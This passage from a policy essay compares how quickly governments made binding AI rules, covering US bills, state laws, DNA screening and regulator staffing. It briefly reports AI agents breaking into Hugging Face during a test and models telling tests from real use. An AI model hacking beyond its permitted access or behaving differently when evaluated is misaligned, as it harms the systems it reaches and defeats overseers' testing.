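| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Introduced in July, since revised by Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | New bill from Senator Adam Schiff |
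| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government's testing body, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, and require people to oversee the work. Developers would be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed outsiders. But most of its measures would not apply until 18 months after it became law, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If the President signed it in early January 2027, most duties would begin in July 2028, more than five and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

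The Commerce Secretary, though, would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a targeted power for serious and immediate dangers. The division seems sensible because officials could stop a dangerous model under a clear statute, which they lacked in June 2026, while CAISI hired evaluators and wrote its standards.

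The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also take time to apply. It gives officials 180 days to write the main rules and requires them to consult the public first. Developers would get a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors. The bill covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Officials may raise the bill's threshold but not lower it, so if smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

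The July text of the bill treats a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. One cause it lists is a model that follows a user's request for help with a biological or cyber weapon, where that help is not publicly available. The bill doesn't address ordinary fraud or fake sexual images.

Drafting was sometimes very quick. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not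 cover the Hugging Face attack that prompted it, because that attack began inside a test with an unreleased model.

Much of the delay came from a dispute over whether federal law should override state laws. The June draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how developers build AI models. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft was the best federal framework yet but harmful overall because it blocked so many state laws. On 19 November Trahan proposed to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined her revised bill by early December. None of the three proposals would now override stronger state laws, which removes one obstacle but may lose the support of companies that wanted a single national rule.

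Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier AI legislation but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because a Republican president can veto it.

### The states

California acted before Congress, though on its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

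New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to soften it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further in requiring annual independent audits, but these begin only in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of these laws.

California's law began to apply 37 months after ChatGPT's release, and New York's will apply after 49. Both states were slower than the EU, whose duties for general-purpose models applied after 32 months. But California gave companies only three months to prepare, compared with a year in the EU.

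In Utah, a bill failed although the legislature seemed ready to pass it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, wrote HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill then died in the Senate. The timing suggests the letter mattered, though senators may have had other doubts. Republican voters didn't punish Fiefia, who beat a sitting senator in the June primary by more than two to one.

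The federal government has tried to restrain other states too. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

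The legislatures in Utah and Colorado both had a written text, but opponents stopped Utah's and helped to weaken Colorado's. The speed of technology therefore doesn't explain either result.

### Synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA from a company by sending it the sequence they want. In 2002 American researchers announced that they had built poliovirus from pieces bought this way, so governments have long known about the danger. AI may add to it by helping people with less training design or assemble something harmful. Even if a chatbot answers their questions, they can do less damage if they cannot get the DNA.

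Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers usually compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they investigate the customer and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA. AI can weaken this check because a sequence redesigned with AI may keep a dangerous function without resembling anything in the databases.

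For years American suppliers screened orders voluntarily. The government issued its first guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden then asked for firmer rules in his executive order on AI, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published them on 29 April 2024. Under OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), scientists with federal research money would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen their orders.

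| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2010 | First voluntary guidance |
| 29 April 2024 | OSTP publishes the framework for federally funded research |
| 26 April 2025 | Suppliers' duties due to begin |
| 5 May 2025 | President Trump orders officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days |
| 5 November 2026 | White House issues a new policy |
| October 2027 | New policy due to apply in full |

*Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gives April 2025 as the date suppliers' duties were due to begin. Trump's order came nine days after that date. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office was still asking OSTP whether a new version existed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Officials finished the new version 549 days after the order, about fifteen months past their own deadline.

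The new policy is stronger than the old one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, describes the requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the standards agency NIST has checked. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job the software has not authorised. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

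So officials used some of the extra time to write a better rule. But they could have kept the 2024 framework in force while they worked, as China's internet regulator did when it replaced its early deepfake rules. Instead, suppliers and scientists spent eighteen months unsure what the government expected of them.

The policy still leaves large gaps. It binds only people who take federal money, so a private laboratory can buy from a supplier that does no screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report in *Science*, describes further objections. The biologist Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but notes that orders below the 50-unit limit escape screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many DNA printers that laboratories already own, because the rules cover only new ones. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part in time.

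Only Congress can require every American supplier to screen. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill in January 2026 that would do this, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, and the House has a bipartisan bill. Neither had become law by mid-November, although the leading suppliers want such a law. "Companies do not usually ask the government to regulate them," Gammack writes, but responsible suppliers lose orders to rivals that skip the checks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds a rare combination of industry support and bipartisan agreement on national security, but still lists gridlock in Congress among the main obstacles.

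### The cases side by side

The table compares the slow cases with the faster ones from China, the United States, the EU and South Korea. The first five rows are fast, meaning a rule became binding within a year of its trigger. The trigger is ChatGPT's release for the general rules on AI models, and the first public harm for the rules on robocalls and fake images. For the other cases, the triggers are the launch of the A100 chip, the October 2023 rule that left chip rental unclear, the release of Fable 5, the Commission's proposal for high-risk systems, and the first guidance on DNA.

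The last five columns cover five possible explanations of speed:

- an authority could act without a new statute;
- no more than a few dozen companies had to comply;
- officials had a draft or earlier rule to adapt when the clock started;
- national security was the main reason for acting;
- no powerful industry blocked or seriously delayed the rule.

| Case | Time to a binding rule | Power existed | Few firms | Text to adapt | National security | Industry did not block |
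|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US halt of Fable 5 | 3 days | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | 18 days | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| South Korea's deepfake crimes | About 7 weeks | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| China's Interim Measures | 258 days | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| EU ban on undressing tools | 338 days | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| US Take It Down Act | 19 months (users) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
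| First US rule on AI chips | 29 months | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 32 months | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| US rule on chip rental | 37 months | Disputed | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | 37 months | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| New York's RAISE Act | 49 months | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Illinois's SB 315 | At least 61 months (audits) | No | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
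| EU rules for high-risk systems | 79 months | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| US rules on synthetic DNA | 17 years | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal law on frontier models | None after 48 months | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Utah's HB 286 | None, failed in 2026 | No | Yes | No | No | Unclear |

Existing legal power best explains the responses that took days. The Commerce Department and the FCC both used statutes that were years old, so neither had to wait for a vote. The power doesn't have to be clear, since Anthropic obeyed the June order at once although lawyers doubted its legal basis. But BIS had its export powers for more than four years before it applied them to AI chips generally. South Korea's legislators had to change a statute and still acted in about a month.

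How many companies a rule covers explains little of the difference. Only a handful of developers would have to comply with a federal frontier law, or with the laws of California, New York and Illinois, yet all of these were slow or have not yet passed. The FCC ruled quickly, and its ruling applied to anyone in the country who makes automated calls. Having few companies to regulate probably helps more once a rule exists. One letter was enough to take Fable 5 away from every user, while the EU's ban on undressing tools has to reach website owners whom nobody can find.

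Having an existing text to adapt helped legislators most. The EU and South Korea moved quickly by adding to a bill or law they already had, and China's regulator reused its earlier rules. But the United States was slow on synthetic DNA even though it also had a text to work from, and the EU was slow on high-risk systems even though it had one from the start.

National security was the main reason for one of the five fast responses and for three of the slow ones. Bullock writes that officials in Washington who had dismissed security risks from AI began to take them seriously after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The halt of Fable 5 came within about two months, but no federal law followed. This may be because officials could use existing export law, whereas senators who cite security still need enough votes to pass a new law.

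No industry blocked the rule in any of the five fast cases. This is the most consistent pattern in the table, but it is nearly circular, because a blocked rule could not have been fast. A fairer test would look at what companies wanted beforehand. Anthropic opposed the June order and lost, and Chinese developers got a milder text but did not stop the rule. The tech trade group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it.

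Companies also want different things. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has circulated its own frontier bill, which would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Under the bill, no official could halt a model alone, as Commerce did to Anthropic in June. The bill would also override some state laws. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent safety tests and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Nvidia used its influence to loosen an existing rule. Lau and colleagues write that the administration allowed sales of the H200 chip to China after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive.

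Synthetic DNA is the hardest case for all five explanations. The President could bind federally funded scientists without a new statute, officials had a finished text, both parties saw a threat to national security, and the main suppliers asked for rules. The policy was still late. No sudden public event had prompted it, such as the Biden robocalls or the flood of images from Grok, and that may be why nobody in the White House seems to have faced consequences for missing the deadline. But a public shock isn't enough on its own, since Congress passed no frontier AI law in the four months after the Hugging Face attack became public.

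A change of government or a change of mind may matter as much as anything in the table. The DNA framework stalled because a new president ordered a replacement, and Utah's bill failed after the White House opposed it. These delays fit Jasanoff's objection better than the pacing problem, because people in power chose them.

### How little sixteen cases can prove

Five explanations that can each be true or false give 2^5 = 32 possible combinations, twice the number of cases. Most combinations therefore have no example, and when several explanations hold at once, nobody can tell which one accounts for a government's speed. The cases are also not independent, since three come from the EU's AI Act and New York's legislators rewrote their law to resemble California's. Several of the entries are matters of judgement.

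In the table, three of the five fast responses are among the seven cases with a clear "Yes" for a text to adapt. If the five were scattered at random among all sixteen cases, at least three would fall among those seven more than one time in three. The pattern by itself is therefore no evidence that drafts save time. The reasons to believe they do come from following individual laws through parliament.

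The pattern for industry looks stronger. Eight cases have a "Yes" in that column, and all five fast responses are among them. The probability of this by chance is the number of ways to choose five cases from those eight, divided by the number of ways to choose five from all sixteen:

56 ÷ 4,368 ≈ 1.3%

But the result depends on the date from which each response is measured. If we measured China's response from 2020, when GPT-3 became available to developers, and the EU ban from 2017, when the first deepfakes appeared, neither would count as fast. That would leave only three fast cases, and the same calculation would give 56 ÷ 560, or 10%.

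## Does fast rulemaking show that governments can handle misuse of obedient AI?

An optimist could use the fast cases to argue that governments can handle the misuse of obedient AI. The argument has four premises:

1. Governments have made binding rules on AI within months.
2. Those rules changed behaviour.
3. The conditions that allowed this also hold for misuse.
4. Future misuse will leave governments as much time to respond.

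The argument holds only if all four premises are true, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41% (0.8^4). If any premise is false, governments might still handle misuse well, but their record so far would be a poor reason to expect it.

Governments have made binding rules within months. One clear case is enough to show that they can act quickly, even if people remember the fast rules and forget the slow ones, but it doesn't show that they will do so next time. The fast rules also dealt mostly with lesser harms than biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Of the five rules that took less than a year, only the halt of Fable 5 was mainly about either, and lawyers doubt that the government had the power to order it.

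### What regulators can check

Companies changed what they did. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, and Chinese developers filed hundreds of services with the CAC. Officials can easily check steps like these, but it takes specialists to tell whether a safeguard works, and regulators have few of them.

The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to Soares, with 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even with those, the office would fall well short of the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation, reported by Lawfare, of at least 160 people supervising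 general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU AI Office has been slow to hire. *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published by the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that staff must be EU citizens, that the office is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the office had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until December 2025. The post was therefore empty while the office oversaw the Code of Practice and began supervising developers.

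The Scientific Panel gives the AI Office some of the skills it lacks, including technical auditing. But the European Commission announced the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), though it had planned to start relying on their alerts in August 2025. The members serve two-year terms and advise the office but do not work for it full time.

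The United States is home to most of the leading developers but spends much less than Britain on testing their models. The American testing centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funding at $15 million this year, including a $5 million government loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. The two ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

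| Body | Resources in 2026 | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety | Can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines |
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10 million budget, plus $5 million from a loan | None of its own |
| UK AI Security Institute | $80 million to $90 million, and more than three times the US centre's staff | None of its own |

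Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told a House hearing in July that the people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte, whose bill would give CAISI, the American centre, $20 million a year, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but then withdrew the proposal.

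The centre has also lost two directors this year. The White House removed the first, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April. His successor resigned about three months later, according to Financial Express's *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and by November the centre still had only an acting director. It had not published any of its model assessments since June, when the administration stopped it from doing so.

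Transformer nevertheless describes the American centre's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but nobody has to listen to them. Although they seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, their findings had little influence on the order of 12 June, which came out of a contest among the president's advisers and some business leaders. A government can evidently change a company's behaviour without much technical skill, but it needs that skill to judge whether the change was worth making.

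The optimist can reply that a small staff is enough to watch a few companies. Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. If it divided its 38 safety staff among six companies, each would have about six people watching it. A law can also make developers pay for outside evaluators, although even fewer people are qualified for that work, according to Lawfare.

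More staff would not solve every problem with testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. Regulators also get much of their information from the companies, according to the open letter that Uuk describes.

The rules changed behaviour that officials can observe from outside. There is much less evidence that they improved developers' safeguards or reduced misuse.

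### Few developers and many users

Two companies design most of the advanced AI chips, and one manufacturer makes nearly all of them. Few companies train the most capable models, and those companies have offices, bank accounts and well-known names. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the government can therefore track what they do without a massive increase in its capacity.

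Users are much harder to monitor. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems each week. Almost all of them are honest. No government could question them all, and few people would want one to try.

Governments often deal with hidden wrongdoers by putting duties on businesses the wrongdoers have to use. Banks must watch for money laundering, and the FCC acted against the fake Biden calls through the phone company that carried them. A developer that runs its own model is in a similar position. Ball lists several tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, such as making safeguards harder to bypass, monitoring for illicit requests, and giving models to the government for testing before release.

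These duties work best when the harm is clear from the request itself. If a boy uploads a photograph of a classmate and asks for a nude version, the developer has enough information to refuse. But if someone asks for a polite letter from a bank, the developer can't tell from the request whether the letter is meant for fraud. It might notice a pattern, such as one customer requesting thousands of such letters, but a careful fraudster can spread the requests over many accounts.

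Even a very accurate monitoring system produces a great many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day, of which one in 100,000 comes from a fraudster. Its monitoring system recognises 99% of the fraudulent requests and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. (These figures are invented.)

fraudulent requests flagged = 10,000 × 0.99 = 9,900

honest requests flagged = 999,990,000 × 0.01 ≈ 10 million

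Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. The developer could block every flagged request and annoy a lot of customers, but no police force could investigate ten million people a day.

Help with biological weapons is easier to block than help with fraud. Few honest users need detailed advice on making a virus more dangerous, so a developer can refuse nearly all such requests and make exceptions for specialists whose identity it has checked. This supports the optimistic view, because the most serious misuse may also be the kind that developers are best placed to stop. But they would have to stop it almost every time, whereas blocking nine out of ten fraudsters would still be very useful.

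The duties also have gaps between companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office supervises AI systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model. National authorities supervise most of the products that other businesses build on that model, and many countries have not properly set up those authorities. A fraudster can pick whichever product has the weakest checks. A developer that publishes a model's weights often cannot monitor how people use it, and Ball notes that users can remove its safeguards, frequently with very little computing power.

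Developers also need a reason to take these duties seriously. Ball proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that would certify developers meeting a high standard of care. A certified developer would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over its customers' misuse. He doubts that a traditional government regulator could adapt quickly enough, and he wants several private bodies to compete so that better methods can emerge.

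Ball's proposal would prevent a pensioner who lost her savings to a fraudster from suing the developer whose chatbot wrote the letter, though she would probably have struggled to win anyway, since she would have to show that the developer was at fault. Developers might also choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but a government with few specialists would have to make them work. Still, the proposal would give companies a financial reason to prevent misuse, which they often lack now.

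The conditions that allowed fast rules therefore only partly apply to misuse. Governments can quickly reach a few large developers and, through them, users whose requests reveal harmful intent. They have no comparable way to reach users who hide their intent or use a tool that nobody monitors.

### How much time will governments have?

METR, an American research organisation, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It uses the time that a skilled person would need for a task, so a "four-hour task" is one that takes such a person four hours, even if the AI finishes it in ten minutes. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that this length was doubling every 4.2 months, counting tasks that models complete 80% of the time. If we round that to four months, the growth during a delay is:

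growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ 4)

China's Interim Measures took effect about 8.5 months after ChatGPT's release, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after it. Under the proposed SAFE AI Act, most duties would begin 18 months after the bill became law. The table also gives results for two other doubling times, one for the period since 2024 and one for the period since 2019. METR calculated both in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) for tasks that models complete half the time.

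| Doubling time | Growth in 8.5 months | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 32 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 7-fold | 71-fold | about 2,000-fold |
| 4 months | 4-fold | 23-fold | 256-fold |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 2.5-fold | 7-fold | 31-fold |

On the middle estimate, if AI could do one-hour tasks when a government began to respond, it could do four-hour tasks by the time a rule as quick as China's took effect. By the time a rule as slow as the EU's applied, it could do 256-hour tasks, equal to more than six weeks of full-time work.

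The figures for long delays are very uncertain. For a delay of 32 months, the highest estimate in the table is more than sixty times the lowest. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks aren't suited to them. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress could slow by 2030, perhaps for lack of data or energy, or that it could speed up if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

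Task length is also a poor measure of danger. METR's tasks mostly involve software, while making a biological weapon also takes a laboratory and practical skill. A model that can do tasks 256 times as long is not 256 times as harmful. It may be no more harmful for misuse that was already easy, such as making fake nude pictures, which Grok could do in a moment. But a small increase in ability could matter a great deal if it made an attack possible for the first time.

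Success rates can also mislead because an attacker may be able to try many times. An attacker whose model fails 95% of the time would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts (1 − 0.95^100). This would be a serious problem for a bank if the attacker could keep trying unnoticed, but less serious if the first few failures set off an alarm.

For misuse, the price of an ability may matter more than the length of the task. Ball estimates that any AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, as developers find more efficient methods and computing costs fall. If that rate held, a $100,000 capability would cost about $20,000 after 8.5 months and $215 after 32 months. An ability that only a well-funded group could afford when the EU started work on its rule would be one a teenager could afford by the time the rule applied. This is a rough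 estimate from 2025, and it covers the cost of the AI but not of any laboratory equipment.

Ball's estimate suggests that once governments see what the newest and most expensive models can do, they have perhaps a year to respond before many more people can afford the same abilities. China's regulator would have met that deadline with time to spare, while the EU and California would have missed it.

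Optimists can answer that governments won't start from nothing next time. The EU can now demand information from developers and order them to reduce a risk, the CAC can add a test to its existing security assessment, and the US government can send another letter. These powers should make future responses quicker than the response to ChatGPT, at least when the danger comes from a company that officials already supervise.

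But a government must notice the danger before it can use these powers. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 and the US government learnt of it within days, but a criminal who finds a weakness will keep quiet. Governments may well have enough time when misuse is gradual and visible, as with fake images. Against a sudden attack that uses a new ability, they would need a safeguard already in place, and the speed of their response afterwards would matter much less.

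### The costs of haste

Some critics would reject the optimist's whole approach because they think governments often should not hurry. In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), the American policy analyst Will Rinehart compares regulation to a "real option", a finance term for the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. A company that waits may learn something that saves it from a bad investment. Likewise, Rinehart argues, a government that waits can see which problems actually arise.

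The argument depends on how much harm happens during the wait. Suppose that officials think a new harm is equally likely to be serious or trivial. A rule would bring a net benefit of 30 if the harm is serious and a net cost of 20 if it is trivial. They could regulate now, or they could wait a year until they know, and then regulate only if the harm is serious. If waiting loses 8 of the benefit:

regulate now: 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5

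wait a year: 0.5 × (30 − 8) = 11

Here the officials should wait. If a year's delay reduced the benefit by 25 instead of 8, waiting would be worth only 2.5, and they should act now. If the harm were irreversible and came within the year, waiting would be worth nothing.

A third choice is to regulate now and repeal the rule after a year if the harm turns out to be trivial. If the loss from an unnecessary rule is only 4 in its first year, this choice is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 4 = 13, slightly better than waiting. Like waiting, a temporary rule leaves the final decision until later. It may be hard to repeal once companies have spent money to comply or officials have come to like it, so an expiry date would help.

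Rinehart also argues that waiting doesn't leave people unprotected, because consumer protection, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI. The FCC's ruling on AI voices supports him, since it needed only a law from 1991. He is less convincing when he writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", because detecting an irreversible harm after it has begun may be of little use.

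In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that people usually greet a new technology with wonder, then fear, and then hasty legislation, a pattern he traces back to the printing press. In his view, general laws on fraud, injury and contracts can already deal with most of what AI does, while laws about one technology are brittle because legislators have to guess how it will develop.

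He also thinks such laws protect large companies from competition. When Mississippi required social networks to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there, and another, Mastodon, said it lacked the means to comply. Something similar could happen with AI if only the largest developers can afford auditors and monitoring systems.

Some of the evidence on AI supports Dickinson. BIS set a chip threshold, and Nvidia designed around it in about a month. The EU's computing threshold may not fit newer ways of improving models. Dickinson also warns that when formal rulemaking becomes too burdensome, agencies turn to guidance and informal pressure, which are harder for the public to check. The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing new models is a good example.

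But general laws can also fit badly, as Kramer's acquittal over the fake Biden calls suggests. Ordinary law also depends on finding the wrongdoer after the harm, and a fraudster overseas may be impossible to find or have no money left. Dickinson doesn't oppose legal changes that are "rare, modest, and general". South Korea came fairly close to that when it quickly extended an existing crime to cover people who make or watch sexual deepfakes, so a government can sometimes act fast without writing a brittle rule.

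The objections to making rules quickly apply most strongly to detailed technical rules for uncertain, reversible harms. They apply less strongly to incident-reporting duties and short emergency orders, which officials can drop if they prove unnecessary.

### When the government is the one misusing AI

Governments can misuse obedient AI too. A ruler who wants to read every citizen's private messages has always needed many people to help, and some of them may refuse or tell a journalist. An obedient AI would read the messages without objecting. BIS cited Chinese surveillance as one reason for its chip controls, but any government could be tempted to use AI this way. Rules written for companies won't necessarily restrain the police or the army.

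Officials can also misuse their power over AI companies by punishing a critic or deciding what a chatbot may say about them. China's rules on political content are an overt example. The evidence from the United States is less clear. According to Transformer, people attributed the removal of the testing centre's director in April partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, says the June order came after a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. The timing doesn't prove that the dispute caused the order, and the government said it was worried about a cyber weapon.

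An independent testing body could help outsiders judge such cases, but the American one is becoming less independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report published by ABC News, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear the White House will alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more of the money and attention it needs.

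Speed adds to the danger that governments will abuse their powers, because the fastest measures largely avoided votes, public consultation and the courts, which are the usual ways to restrain officials. But slow governments abuse their powers too, and if governments stayed out of AI altogether, the companies would keep the power to decide who can use it.

A law could keep most of the speed by applying these checks after an order is issued. For example, an official could halt a model at once, but the halt would lapse after two weeks unless the government published its reasons and persuaded a judge to extend it. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under such a law Commerce would have had to defend it in court or let it expire. The law would not limit a government's own use of AI, and people would still depend on courts, legislators and a free press for that.

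### What researchers can leave to governments

Some technical researchers work on making AI do what people tell it to do, and expect governments to deal with misuse. The evidence supports part of that division of labour. Governments can make large developers adopt a safeguard, report incidents or withdraw a model that the developers run themselves, sometimes within a year. A researcher who invents a good way to detect requests for help with a biological weapon can reasonably hope that a government will require the main developers to use it.

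The evidence does not support expecting governments to control users without new technical safeguards. To stop misuse, governments rely mostly on developers to refuse requests and monitor customers, and developers need technical research to do that well. For example, the EU's ban on undressing tools requires "reasonable" safeguards, which someone has to invent. Much of the work of preventing misuse therefore falls to researchers, even if they leave the problem to governments.

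They could provide better monitoring. In the invented example of the billion requests, suppose researchers cut the share of honest requests wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.01%. False alarms would fall from ten million a day to 100,000, and about one flag in eleven would be correct instead of one in a thousand. There would still be too many flags for the police to investigate, but a developer could do it. Regulators would also benefit from tests that a model cannot recognise as tests.

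Researchers could also work temporarily for a regulator. Kratsios told Congress that he wants the American testing centre to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in government. A few dozen would make a noticeable difference, since the AI Office's whole safety team had 38 people in July.

Researchers have the least reason to rely on governments to prevent the gravest misuse, because safeguards against it have to be in place before the first serious attempt. No government has yet shown that it can reliably put such safeguards in place that early for AI. A researcher who makes models more capable and more obedient before those safeguards exist is therefore taking a risk, even if governments respond to the first disaster within days.
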